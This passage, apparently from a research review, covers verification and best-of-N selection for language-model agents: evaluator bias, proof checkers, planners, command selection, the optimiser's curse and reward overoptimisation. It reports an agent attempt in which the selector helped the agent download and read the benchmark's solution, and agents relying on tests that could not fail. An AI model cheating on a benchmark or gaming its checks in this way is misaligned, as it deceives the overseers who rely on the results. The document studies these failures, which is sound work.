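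On school mathematics, most medium and large models had a positive gap. The gap, as a share of the room left for improvement, grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model. But when Song and colleagues trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, the gap nearly vanished within two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied. A single answer became more likely to be right, but a large batch became less likely to contain a right answer. The process adds no new information, and the model's blind spots as an evaluator remain.

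For factual knowledge, whether judging is easier than producing seems to depend on who supplies the candidate answer. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease. Every model learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before it could produce the answer itself. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real facts with patchy coverage, such as old basketball scores. These findings seem to contradict Song's trivia result. One likely reason is that Davidson and colleagues supplied the right and wrong answers, whereas Song's models had to judge their own mistakes, which they had found plausible enough to make. Song's models were also weaker and checked answers more crudely.

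Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on altered versions of the facts. The models gave the new answer when asked, but as evaluators they often accepted both the new answer and the old one. Nothing in their training had marked the old answer as wrong. If this carries over to agents, an evaluator that has learned a tool's new commands may still approve the obsolete ones.

### Models judging their own work

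*When Does Verification Pay Off?* compares 37 models on nine sets of tasks. The gain from checking was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from a different family of models. It was also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for questions that depend on knowledge. Self-checking gave almost no gain for the strongest models in the study, which had extra training in reasoning.

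A likely explanation is that these models already check their work while they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from one family of reasoning models and 73% of those from another, compared with 1–2% for two older families. Counting phrases is a crude measure, but the result is consistent with test incorporation, in which the generator already applies the evaluator's test, so a separate round of checking by the same model adds little.

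*Verification Mirage* also found that models judging medical images were much more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models. Across the six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher if the answer was the model's own. A model that accepts 30% of other models' errors would then accept roughly 50% to 79% of its own.

A model can be lenient towards its own errors without recognising its own writing. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model checked wrong answers that it had not produced. The more plausible the wrong answer, the less often the model corrected it. It changed 99% of answers that had nothing to do with the question, 93% of the easy wrong ones and 75% of the hard ones. A model naturally finds its own errors plausible, so it would correct them less often even if it had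 no bias towards its own work. The practical remedy is to use an evaluator that makes different mistakes from the generator, and hiding who wrote the answer won't achieve that.

### Judging long arguments

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language are closer to plans than trivia answers are, since one bad step can ruin everything after it. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge AI-written proofs of olympiad problems that human experts had already graded. They scored each model by averaging its success rates at accepting correct proofs and rejecting flawed ones. The scores ranged from 76.6% for a small open model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the 20% generator from the start of this section, an evaluator that was right 87.7% of the time on both kinds would raise the share of good candidates to 64%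 of those accepted, a large gain that would still leave more than a third of them bad.

The small models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated the faulty reasoning and agreed with it, or filled in a missing step themselves and passed the proof without mentioning the gap. Naik and colleagues found that different instructions helped the models catch different errors. With the strictest set, one small model identified 108 of 140 known errors, and combining twelve sets caught nearly all of them. But instructions tuned to find errors also led models to reject up to 37% of correct proofs. The team's final version ran twelve checks and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight, which brought small models close to the large ones.

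Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, also improved a model's judgement by changing how it checked answers. They trained it to write a procedure for comparing two answers and then follow it. The procedure serves as a rubric, so nobody has to write one for each task.

Expert graders aren't a perfect standard either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad, and two experts marked each solution from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Even so, they agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models agreed with the expert marks. The planted errors were often subtle, so they were harder to catch than a typical student's mistakes,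 but subtle errors also matter most when an evaluator has to choose between polished candidates.

A stronger generator can make its evaluator inadequate, so some developers improve the two together. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned both to write proofs and to find faults in them. The developers used the fault-finding to train the proof-writing. When the proofs became too hard to judge in one pass, they spent more computing power on checking them and used the results to train a better evaluator. They also checked whether the faults the evaluator reported were real, because an evaluator can invent faults as well as miss them.

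### Proof checkers

A proof checker removes nearly all of this uncertainty about whether an argument is valid. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. Its *kernel*, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so nobody has to understand the proof or trust the model that wrote it. *FormalProofBench* (2026) uses Lean to test models on university-level mathematics. Each task states the problem in ordinary language and in Lean, and the model has up to 40 turns to find a proof that the kernel accepts.

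Proof checkers can even handle claims that something never happens. The generator has to supply an argument that covers every possible case, and the checker's kernel checks that argument rather than trying each case. A claim that nothing goes wrong can then be checked quickly, as long as someone can state it formally and the generator can find a proof.

AI systems used machine-checked proofs on a large scale in 2026. Lean checked several AI-written proofs of results that mathematicians had sought for decades. The same method works for software, where a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. That would be a far stronger guarantee than passing a million tests, but it would not show what happens with larger inputs or whether the program gives the right answer.

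When a proof checker is reliable, most of the remaining errors are in the statement being proved. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of names and writes the requirement as "the output is in alphabetical order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The requirement should also have said that the output contains the same names as the input. The checker can't detect this omission because it checks the proof only against the written requirement.

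How serious this is depends on the subject. The formal statement of a famous conjecture is usually short, and many mathematicians can check that it and the definitions it uses express what was intended. A full description of what a large program should do can be as long as the program. Nobody knows how to write down "the best one for me" in Wentworth's refrigerator example. A formal guarantee for an agent acting in the world would also need a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world.

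### Planners with external validators

Automated planning, a much older field than language models, already has such descriptions for limited settings. Researchers write them in a formal language called PDDL, which lists each action's *preconditions* (what must be true before the action) and its *effects*. A validator can then step through a plan, checking that each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and that the goal is true at the end. This check takes little computation, even if finding the plan took a long search.

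Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed combining such checkers with language models in a design they called *LLM-Modulo*. The language model proposes a plan, external checkers report its errors, and the model tries again until a plan passes. Within the formal description, the system is as reliable as its checkers, however unreliable the model is. A poor generator takes longer or leaves the task unsolved, but the checkers still reject its invalid plans.

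Language models have since become better planners. *Planning in the LLM Era*, a 2026 position paper by Katz, Kokel and colleagues, cites results in which GPT-5 solved nearly as many standard planning problems as a strong conventional planner. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers disguised the problems, and it needed far more computing power than the conventional planner. Katz and colleagues therefore recommend using the language model once, to write a planner for a whole family of problems. People can test that planner and then run it with little computing power.

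In one version, the language model writes the PDDL description and a conventional planner finds the plans. The description may still be wrong, just as a proof that passes a proof checker may prove a statement that was written incorrectly. According to Katz and colleagues, most such systems check that the description is well formed, but rarely catch missing preconditions or unintended side effects. Suppose the description says that deleting a folder frees disk space, but omits the precondition that no running program is using the folder. The validator will then accept a plan that deletes the database's files while the database is running.

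Some planning problems can't be fully described in advance. Katz and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends payments through an app. Whether a payment is possible may not be clear until the app responds, and if the instruction is to pay "all" of the user's friends, the number of friends is unknown at the start. Such an agent has to gather information and revise its plan as it goes, so a validator has to check the revised plan as well as the original.

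## How much does selecting among candidates improve an agent's actions?

An evaluator that picks an agent's next command must judge it without knowing what it will do, whereas one that grades a finished proof can read the whole proof. Even so, in two 2026 studies of terminal agents, having a stronger model pick each command raised success rates by 3 to 18 percentage points. When a model picked among its own candidate commands, the gain ranged from roughly nothing to 6 points. Both kinds of selection can multiply the computation an agent needs.

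### A choice at every turn

In what Bhandari and colleagues call *turn-level best-of-N*, a generator model drafts N commands at every turn, and a second model, the selector, picks one. The selector doesn't see the generator's reasoning. It is instructed to pick the command most likely to make genuine progress, and to penalise commands that repeat a failed step or submit the work too early. An attempt ends when the agent submits its work, runs out of room in its context window (the text it can take in at once) or reaches the eight-hour limit.

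The team made four attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The generators were Qwen3.6-35B and the much larger K2-Horizon-375B. The selectors were Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which both do better on these tasks than either generator. The table shows averages over the two selectors, except in the last column, which shows the range.

| Generator | Commands per turn | Solved | Wrong submission | Out of context | Turns | Output tokens |
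|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 44.9% | 5.3% | 65 | 1× |
| | 4 | 52.8% | 38.5% | 6.0% | 40 | 5.2–5.7× |
| | 8 | 55.2% | 34.6% | 5.9% | 34 | 8.2–8.7× |
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 20.2% | 4.2% | 70 | 1× |
| | 4 | 77.9% | 19.5% | 1.1% | 41 | 3.6–3.9× |
| | 8 | 76.7% | 20.9% | 0.1% | 35 | 5.6–6.3× |

Drawing only two commands gave much the same results as drawing one.

The averages combine selectors that gave different results. Going from four commands to eight raised Qwen3.6's successes from 189 to 207 out of 356 when Kimi-K3 chose, but they went from 187 to 186 when DeepSeek chose. The longer list seems to have helped only Kimi-K3, although some of the difference could be chance. K2-Horizon had nine fewer successes out of 712 attempts with eight commands than with four, which is too small a decline to show that a longer list hurts, though there are reasons why it can.

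### What the selectors changed

Bhandari and colleagues sorted the commands by type and compared the selectors' choices with random picks from the same lists. The selectors favoured commands that edited a file, ran a test or tried out the latest edit, and avoided commands that only read files or could not run. They also favoured commands that chained several steps, which helps explain why attempts took 40–50% fewer turns.

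One task asked for a C program that does the same thing as a compiled one. By turn 47, K2-Horizon had worked out the algorithm, but six of its eight drafts kept analysing the compiled program. Kimi-K3 picked the one draft that started writing the C program, and the agent later solved the task. In four ordinary attempts, the agent never wrote the required file.

Selection fixed different problems in the two generators. Qwen3.6 improved because it submitted fewer wrong answers. K2-Horizon's wrong submissions stayed near 20%, and most of its gain came from finishing before it ran out of context. With four commands, 1.2 points of its 4.6-point gain came from fewer crashes of the test environment or the grader, perhaps because shorter attempts left less time for crashes.

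The team also used a language model to look for bad behaviors in 360 attempts at harder tasks. Selection reduced the share of attempts with looping by 14 to 18 percentage points for both generators. With Qwen3.6, it also reduced the share that relied on tests that could not fail, from 58% to a little over 40%. With K2-Horizon, that share started at 18% and did not improve, which is consistent with its steady rate of wrong submissions. The language model used for this analysis was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so it may have shared biases with one of the selectors.

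A selector can also make an agent fail a task that the generator would have solved alone. One task required a report that labelled its entries source_a, source_b and source_c. Six of Qwen3.6's eight drafts used these labels, but Kimi-K3 chose a draft that used a, b and c because that draft ran its script as well as writing it. Only one draft with the right labels also ran its script, and Kimi-K3 predicted that it would crash. The chosen script crashed. The agent repaired it, checked the report against the same wrong labels, and submitted it with Kimi-K3's approval. Without a selector, Qwen3.6 had solved this task in all four attempts.

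The team found little sign that choosing whatever looks like progress encourages cheating. A judge flagged 0.7% of successful attempts with selection and 0.9% of those without. In one flagged attempt, however, the selector repeatedly chose commands that helped the agent download and read the benchmark's own solution.

### When do better choices add up to a better agent?

Let V(s) be the probability that the original agent, working without a selector, solves the task from situation s. Let Q(s, a) be the probability that it does so if it runs command a now and then continues as usual. The *advantage* of the command is

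A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

A positive advantage means that the command is better than what the agent would do on average. Bhandari and colleagues use a 2002 result by Kakade and Langford to relate these advantages to overall success. For a task that ends in success or failure, with no discount for delay, it says that

success with selection − success without it = the average, over attempts made with selection, of the sum of A(s, a) across all turns.

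Selection therefore does no harm overall if the chosen commands have an average advantage of zero or more, so the selector can make mistakes at some turns if it makes up for them at others. The advantage at each turn is how much better the best command on the list is than the agent's average, minus how much the selector loses by not choosing that command. Drawing more commands improves the best one on the list but may also increase the selector's loss.

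The condition measures advantages as if the original agent made all the later choices, but it averages them over the situations that the agent reaches *with* selection. A small example shows why both details matter.

Suppose an agent can start a task by working slowly, which succeeds 50% of the time, or by writing a quick draft. It works slowly in 90% of attempts. When it writes a draft, it can test it, which it does 80% of the time, or submit it untested. It succeeds 80% of the time if it tests the draft and 30% if it doesn't. The success rate after drafting is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, and the agent's overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.52.

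If both options are always on the list, a selector that always picks whichever seems closest to finishing starts with the quick draft, which has an advantage of 0.70 − 0.52 = +0.18. It then submits the draft untested, which has an advantage of 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. The advantages sum to −0.22, so success falls from 52% to 30%. Writing a draft was a good choice only because the original agent would probably have tested it.

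A developer who evaluated this selector on the original agent's records would probably approve it. Only one attempt in ten reaches the second decision, so the selector makes the better choice in 100 of every 110 recorded decisions. The total advantage of its choices over those records averages 0.18 − 0.1 × 0.40 = +0.14 per attempt, which wrongly suggests a gain of 14 points.

Estimating a command's advantage would require saving the machine's state and having the agent finish the task from there many times. Bhandari and colleagues instead measured overall success, which tests the whole loop directly but doesn't identify the turns where the selector chose badly.

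### When a model selects among its own commands

Kang and colleagues, working independently on the same idea, also tested a model as its own selector. TMAX-9B, a small model trained for terminal work, drafted eight commands per turn on 98 tasks, with three attempts per task.

| Selector | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| TMAX-9B, choosing from the whole list | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing commands in pairs | 54.8% |
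| TMAX-9B, comparing in pairs after extra training | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, choosing from the whole list | 68.0% |

TMAX-9B could barely improve on its first draft when it saw the whole list of commands at once, but comparing them two at a time raised its success rate from 50.0% to 54.8%. That is only 14 more successes in 294 attempts, which would be weak evidence alone. However, the team repeated the test in seven other combinations of model, benchmark and agent software. Success rose in six of them, by up to 5.6 points, and stayed the same in the seventh.

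Models' tendency to judge their own mistakes leniently, described in the previous section, may matter less here, because the model wrote every command on the list and equal leniency towards all of them would not change their order. But if the model doesn't understand what a command does, the same gap in knowledge can still lead it to write a bad command and then approve it.

Kang and colleagues trained the selector further on about 117,000 comparisons written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Afterwards, about two thirds of its clear errors still concerned what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment. The trained selector and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the same command first in 68% of situations in the first four turns of an attempt, but in only 54% between turns 17 and 32. GPT-5.6 Sol isn't always right, but this drop suggests that testing a selector only on early turns would overstate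 how well it performs.

### Selecting actions or whole attempts

Selecting among finished attempts gives the evaluator more evidence. In one example from Kwok and colleagues, two attempts both made a database query faster. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and checked that the results matched. The other never compared the results on the real database. An evaluator could see this difference in the finished records but not in the agents' first commands.

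Evaluators can still easily choose wrongly. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the evaluator, Kwok and colleagues' method preferred the successful attempt over a failed one about 78% of the time, so its *selection error*, the probability of preferring the worse of two candidates, was about 22%. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) compares evaluators on a fixed pool of attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0. The success rate was 80.9% when Gemini 3.0 Flash chose, 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose, and 90.2% when the choice was made by a model with only 4 billion parameters trained on annotated failures.

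Kang and colleagues compared both kinds of selection on three sizes of TMAX, with each model acting as its own evaluator.

| | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary attempt | 38.8% | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Best of three attempts | 34.7% | 55.1% | 73.5% |
| Best of eight commands per turn | 41.5% | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| Both together | 39.8% | 61.2% | 77.6% |
| At least one success in three ordinary attempts | 57.1% | 69.4% | 82.7% |

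For the two larger models, both methods worked about equally well, and combining them worked better than either alone. The smallest model solved 57% of tasks at least once in three tries, but it was so poor at recognising its good attempts that it did worse when choosing among several attempts than when making just one.

Sun and colleagues found a similar tie with a stronger evaluator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, choosing among three candidates. Across six benchmarks, a 9-billion-parameter agent averaged 38.9% whether the evaluator chose among whole attempts or among actions, up from 34.5% without selection. The better method depended on the task. On BrowseComp, where agents search the web for hard-to-find facts, choosing among whole attempts scored 41.5% and choosing among actions 37.5%. On Doc2Repo, where agents build a software project from scratch, choosing among actions scored 42.1% and choosing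 among whole attempts 32.5%. A likely reason is that a large project needs many good steps in a row, so all three complete attempts may contain a serious mistake.

Candidates also have to differ in their underlying ideas. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025), in *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, had models write short sketches of solutions to programming problems and then turn each sketch into code many times. The success rate for a given sketch tended towards either 0% or 100%, so drawing more programs from a bad sketch is mostly wasted effort. They then had models combine different observations about a problem into varied plans before writing code. With 200 programs per problem, this raised the share of problems for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, produced at least one correct program from 55.6% to 77.0%. An agent would still need tests or another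 evaluator to find the correct program.

### Predicting what an action will do

An evaluator could also use a *world model*, which predicts how the environment will respond to an action, to compare the likely results of actions before the agent runs any of them. Unlike a chess program, a terminal agent would have to rely on a learned model. Developers could also use this model to block harmful actions.

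Sun and colleagues doubt that language-model agents should try to predict a command's exact output, because it depends on details of files and running programs that are hard to predict, and an invented output could mislead the agent. Their system instead predicts whether an action will contribute to the task, rewrites it if not, and then runs it to get the real output. With a 35-billion-parameter agent, this raised the average score from 42.2% to 48.8%, compared with 45.4% for choosing among three drafts.

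The prediction has to be good, though. When the agent's own model did this job without special training, success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 fell from 37.1% to 30.7%. Rewriting drafts also worked better than rejecting them and asking the agent for new ones. This suggests that sometimes none of the agent's drafts contained a good action, so no selector could have picked one.

In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) obtained a large gain by choosing between only two candidates. Their robot repeatedly drafts two short sequences of movements, and a small evaluator picks the one more likely to end in success. The evaluator learns from records of the same robot's earlier attempts, labelled only with final success or failure, and doesn't simulate what will happen.

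In simulation, the robot succeeded 78.8% of the time without selection, 77.5% with a random choice between the two drafts and 82.3% with the evaluator. On three real tasks, such as putting a soft toy on a plate, successes rose from 67 to 101 out of 150 trials (44.7% to 67.3%). The improvement on one of them, taking a cube out of a drawer, was small enough to be due to chance. Bhandari and colleagues found no such benefit from choosing between two drafts, but they used general-purpose models as selectors. Hsieh and colleagues trained a separate evaluator for every task, which would be impractical for an agent that has to handle whatever a user asks.

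### What selection costs

The robot's evaluator added 5.4% to the time per decision in simulation. GPT-6 Astra did no better at the same choice and took about 7.4 seconds, ten times as long.

Selection takes much more computation in language-model agents. With eight drafts per turn, K2-Horizon wrote nearly five times as much text as usual and Qwen3.6 about six times. The increase was less than eightfold because attempts took about half as many turns. These figures exclude the selector's output, which for Qwen3.6 was at least twice as much text as the generator writes in an ordinary attempt. They also exclude the computation the selector uses to read the history at every turn.

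At that price, a developer might do better to give the whole task to the selector. Kimi-K3 alone solves about 88% of these tasks in public tests that used different agent software, while Qwen3.6 solved 58% with Kimi-K3 choosing among eight drafts. A much stronger selector is a good way to find out what a generator's drafts contain, but it is practical only if the stronger model can't do the work itself.

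A small evaluator is easier to justify. The trained TMAX-9B, choosing among its own commands, did as well as the untrained version choosing among five complete attempts, at about a third of the cost. Using the trained selector within each of three attempts and then choosing among the three reached 66.3%, while choosing among seven ordinary attempts reached 59.2% and cost more.

Even so, comparing commands in pairs made the untrained TMAX-9B write about 126,000 tokens of judgements per attempt, versus 600 when it chose from a list. Answering with a single letter instead of an explanation cut the total cost by about a fifth and slightly improved the 9-billion-parameter model's results, but lowered success for the other two sizes. Both teams suggest spending less effort on some turns, but neither has tested how to choose them.

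## Why can considering more candidates make the choice worse?

Considering more candidates can make the choice worse only if the evaluator is imperfect. Each extra draw might then add a better candidate, but it might also add a bad one that the evaluator overrates. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate, so as N grows, the result depends increasingly on how accurate the evaluator is for the few candidates it scores highest. Best-of-64, for example, picks from the top-scoring 1% of the generator's output nearly half the time. An evaluator that is accurate on average can still be wrong about those candidates.

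### The winner's score is too high

Suppose all the candidates are equally good, and each score is the true value plus a random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is unbiased, but the candidate selected for having the highest score is the one with the highest error. Its score overstates its true value by 0.56 on average with two candidates, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with 100. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and warned that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased.

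The winner's score tends to overstate its value even when the candidates aren't equally good or the errors aren't normally distributed. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best candidate and is worth no more, so its score minus its value is at least as large as the same difference for the best candidate. That difference averages zero for the best candidate, so it averages at least zero for the winner.

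The overstatement shrinks when the candidates are easy to tell apart. For three candidates whose true values are one unit apart, the evaluator picks the best one 73% of the time, and the winner's score is 0.54 too high on average. At two units apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The overstatement figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which fixed a simulation error that had made the original ones far too small. Errors that the candidates share also matter less. If an evaluator overrates every candidate by the same amount, their order doesn't change, and selection adds no further overstatement.

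An inflated score does harm when someone relies on it. Suppose an overseer lets an agent carry out any plan that scores above 2, and every plan the agent can think of is worth 0. A single plan passes by luck 2.3% of the time. If the agent drafts 100 plans and submits the highest-scoring one, that plan passes 90% of the time.

The optimiser's curse alone doesn't make the choice worse, though. Suppose the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the winner's lead in score then reflects a higher true value. With ten candidates, the winner scores 2.18 above the average candidate and is worth 1.09 more. With 100, it scores 3.55 above average and is worth 1.77 more. The gap between the winner's score and its true value grows, but the true value still rises. Extra candidates make the choice worse only if the errors behave differently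 at high scores or for bad candidates.

### Goodhart's law

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes the failures of best-of-N as a case of Goodhart's law, which in its popular version says that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in the 1970s, while writing about monetary policy. He noted that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control.

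*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms covered by Goodhart's law. In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that inflate it, which is the optimiser's curse. In the *extremal* variant, the score tracks true value over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. In the *causal* variant, the score and the value are correlated, but the score doesn't cause the value. For instance, good reports may tend to be long, but padding a report doesn't improve it. In the *adversarial* variant, another agent exploits the score for its own ends.

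The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Discounting every score towards the average corrects for lucky errors, but it doesn't change which candidate ranks first if all the scores are equally noisy. It also doesn't help when scores stop tracking quality at the extremes.

### When the best wrong candidate beats the best right one

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses tasks where each candidate is either right or wrong. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring right candidate outscores the highest-scoring wrong one, so whether increasing N helps depends on which of these two top scores grows faster.

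Suppose that right candidates' scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ_r and standard deviation σ_r, and wrong candidates' scores follow one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln m).

The mean stays fixed as candidates are added, while the standard deviation multiplies a term that keeps growing. The group with the higher mean therefore has the advantage when there are few candidates, but with enough candidates the group with the larger standard deviation wins, however low its mean. This gives four patterns, which Yano and colleagues call phases.

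| | Right candidates' scores vary more | Wrong candidates' scores vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Right candidates score higher on average | Success keeps rising | Success rises, then falls |
| Wrong candidates score higher on average | Success falls, then rises | Success keeps falling |

The top right-hand pattern is the dangerous one, because a developer who tests only small values of N sees nothing but improvement. To estimate when the trend reverses, Yano and colleagues set the two maximums equal. Both groups grow in proportion to the total number of candidates n, so to a first approximation the same √(2 ln n) applies to both:

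μ_r + σ_r√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n).

Solving for n gives the turnover scale

n* = exp((μ_r − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_r)²)).

If scores have a standard deviation of 1 for right candidates and 1.5 for wrong ones, and right candidates score 1 point higher on average, n* is e², or about 7. If they score 2 points higher, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. A modest improvement in the evaluator's average judgement can therefore allow a much larger search. A small change in the spread matters just as much, because the spread is squared in the denominator.

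This is only a leading-order estimate. It leaves out what share of candidates are right, and the approximation for the maximum is crude when n is small. Yano and colleagues describe n* as the scale at which wrong candidates catch up, not the exact best number to draw. A direct calculation for the same example, assuming that half of all candidates are right, shows that the two can be far apart.

| Candidates drawn | Success, advantage of 1 point | Success, advantage of 2 points |
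|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 65% | 82% |
| 25 | 58% | 87% |
| 100 | 45% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 78% |
| 3,000 | 12% | 72% |

With the smaller advantage, success peaks at 5 candidates, close to the estimate of 7. With the larger advantage, it peaks at around 25 and has fallen 15 points by 3,000. In that case, a developer who used n* as the number of drafts would draw far too many. The curve is very flat around the second peak, so drawing 100 candidates instead of 25 takes much more computation but lowers success only slightly.

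Success falls because a score can be so high that it becomes evidence against a candidate. If wrong candidates in the first column score 0 on average and right ones score 1, a candidate that scores 1.8 has a 69% chance of being right. The chance falls to 37% at a score of 4 and 12% at 5, because few right candidates score that high. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate, so with a large N it tends to pick one with such a score.

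### Heavy-tailed errors

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, consider true values that vary continuously between a worst and a best possible value. They first assume that the errors are independent of the true value. The outcome for very large N then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose true values range from 0 to 10 and a candidate scores 100. The evaluator's error is then between 90, if the candidate is worth 10, and 100, if it is worth 0. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 90 is vastly more likely than one of 100, so the candidate is almost certainly excellent. Under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which extreme errors are uncommon but not vanishingly rare, the two errors can be almost equally likely. The score is then evidence of an unusually large error but provides little information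 about the candidate's value.

With normally distributed scoring errors, the expected true value of the chosen candidate keeps rising towards the best possible as the number of candidates grows. With errors from a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat fatter tails, it levels off above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the average, so a very large search does no better than picking at random.

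When an evaluator's errors are normally distributed, considering more candidates is safe only if the size of those errors doesn't depend on the candidate's quality. If the evaluator is noisier on bad candidates, best-of-N can do worse than picking at random, just as it can when answers are either right or wrong and the wrong ones' scores vary more. A learned evaluator could plausibly have this weakness, because there are many more ways for a plan to be bad than good, and training examples are unlikely to cover them all.

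An evaluator's average accuracy can be high even when considering more candidates makes the choice worse. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the evaluator ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but extra candidates eventually did harm.

### How far can selection move the output?

Best-of-N changes which outputs are likely without changing the generator. Researchers measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-N, it is at most

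log N − (N − 1)/N,

where log is the natural logarithm.

The derivation assumes that no two candidates have the same score. Let u be the fraction of the generator's possible outputs that score lower than a given output. Best-of-N returns that output if it is drawn and the other N − 1 draws all score lower, so best-of-N multiplies its probability by N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs that best-of-N returns. The average of log u over those outputs is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that when ties are possible, this expression is an upper bound and the actual divergence can be much smaller.

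The bound is 0.19 for two candidates, 1.40 for ten, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in N adds only about 2.3, so by this measure best-of-N seems a mild form of optimisation. But the same derivation shows that it can make an output up to N times as likely as before. If one draft in 10,000 has a flaw that makes the evaluator rank it first, choosing among eight drafts will select a flawed one less than 0.1% of the time, while choosing among 10,000 will do so 63% of the time.

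A small divergence does not guarantee safety, however. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), proved that when an evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, a system can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying very close to the original generator and gaining almost no true value. It does this by giving a tiny probability to outputs with extremely high scores. Best-of-N doesn't deliberately aim for such outputs, but the result shows that distance from the generator is a poor substitute for knowing how the evaluator errs.

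### What experiments have found

In an early example from language models, Cobbe and colleagues trained an evaluator to pick among solutions to school mathematics problems (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to decline. They suggested that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the evaluator rates highly.

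Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Human judgements of true value would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model as the "true" standard and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then ran best-of-N with a smaller model as the evaluator and scored the winners with the large one. This let them measure *overoptimisation*, in which true value falls while the score rises. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in true value closely followed

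d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the evaluator. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Because divergence grows so slowly with N, the second point can be a long way off. If the peak is at ten candidates, the gain disappears at about 740. Larger evaluators, and those with more training data, overoptimised less. The "true" standard was itself a reward model, though, so the smaller ones may have learned it more easily than they would have learned what people value.

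In later experiments on tasks with known answers, Yu and colleagues had a small language model answer school mathematics questions and used a reward model from 2023 to choose among the answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On a set of harder and more varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They attribute such failures to unusual answers that the reward model scored highly because of their formatting and surface patterns. Lowering the scores of unusual answers prevented much of the decline.

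Stronger evaluators do better, but a rise in average accuracy can hide declines on some problems. Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score Brown and colleagues' collection of 10,000 answers per problem. With one of these models, increasing the number of candidates from 32 to 8,192 raised overall accuracy from 33.5% to 39.5%, but lowered it from 15.7% to 4.9% on the problems where extra candidates hurt. The researchers picked out those problems because success on them declined, which exaggerates the fall. Still, an agent's user faces one problem at a time and doesn't know which group it belongs to.

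Yano and colleagues report averages for 18 combinations of reward model and answer set. Right answers scored higher on average in all 18, but wrong answers' scores varied more in 16. By the four-phase analysis, success should eventually fall in most of these cases, though in practice it may never do so. For one reward model, the averages on school mathematics give an n* of about 120, but on a weaker generator's answers to harder problems, the two spreads are so similar that n* has more than 300 digits.

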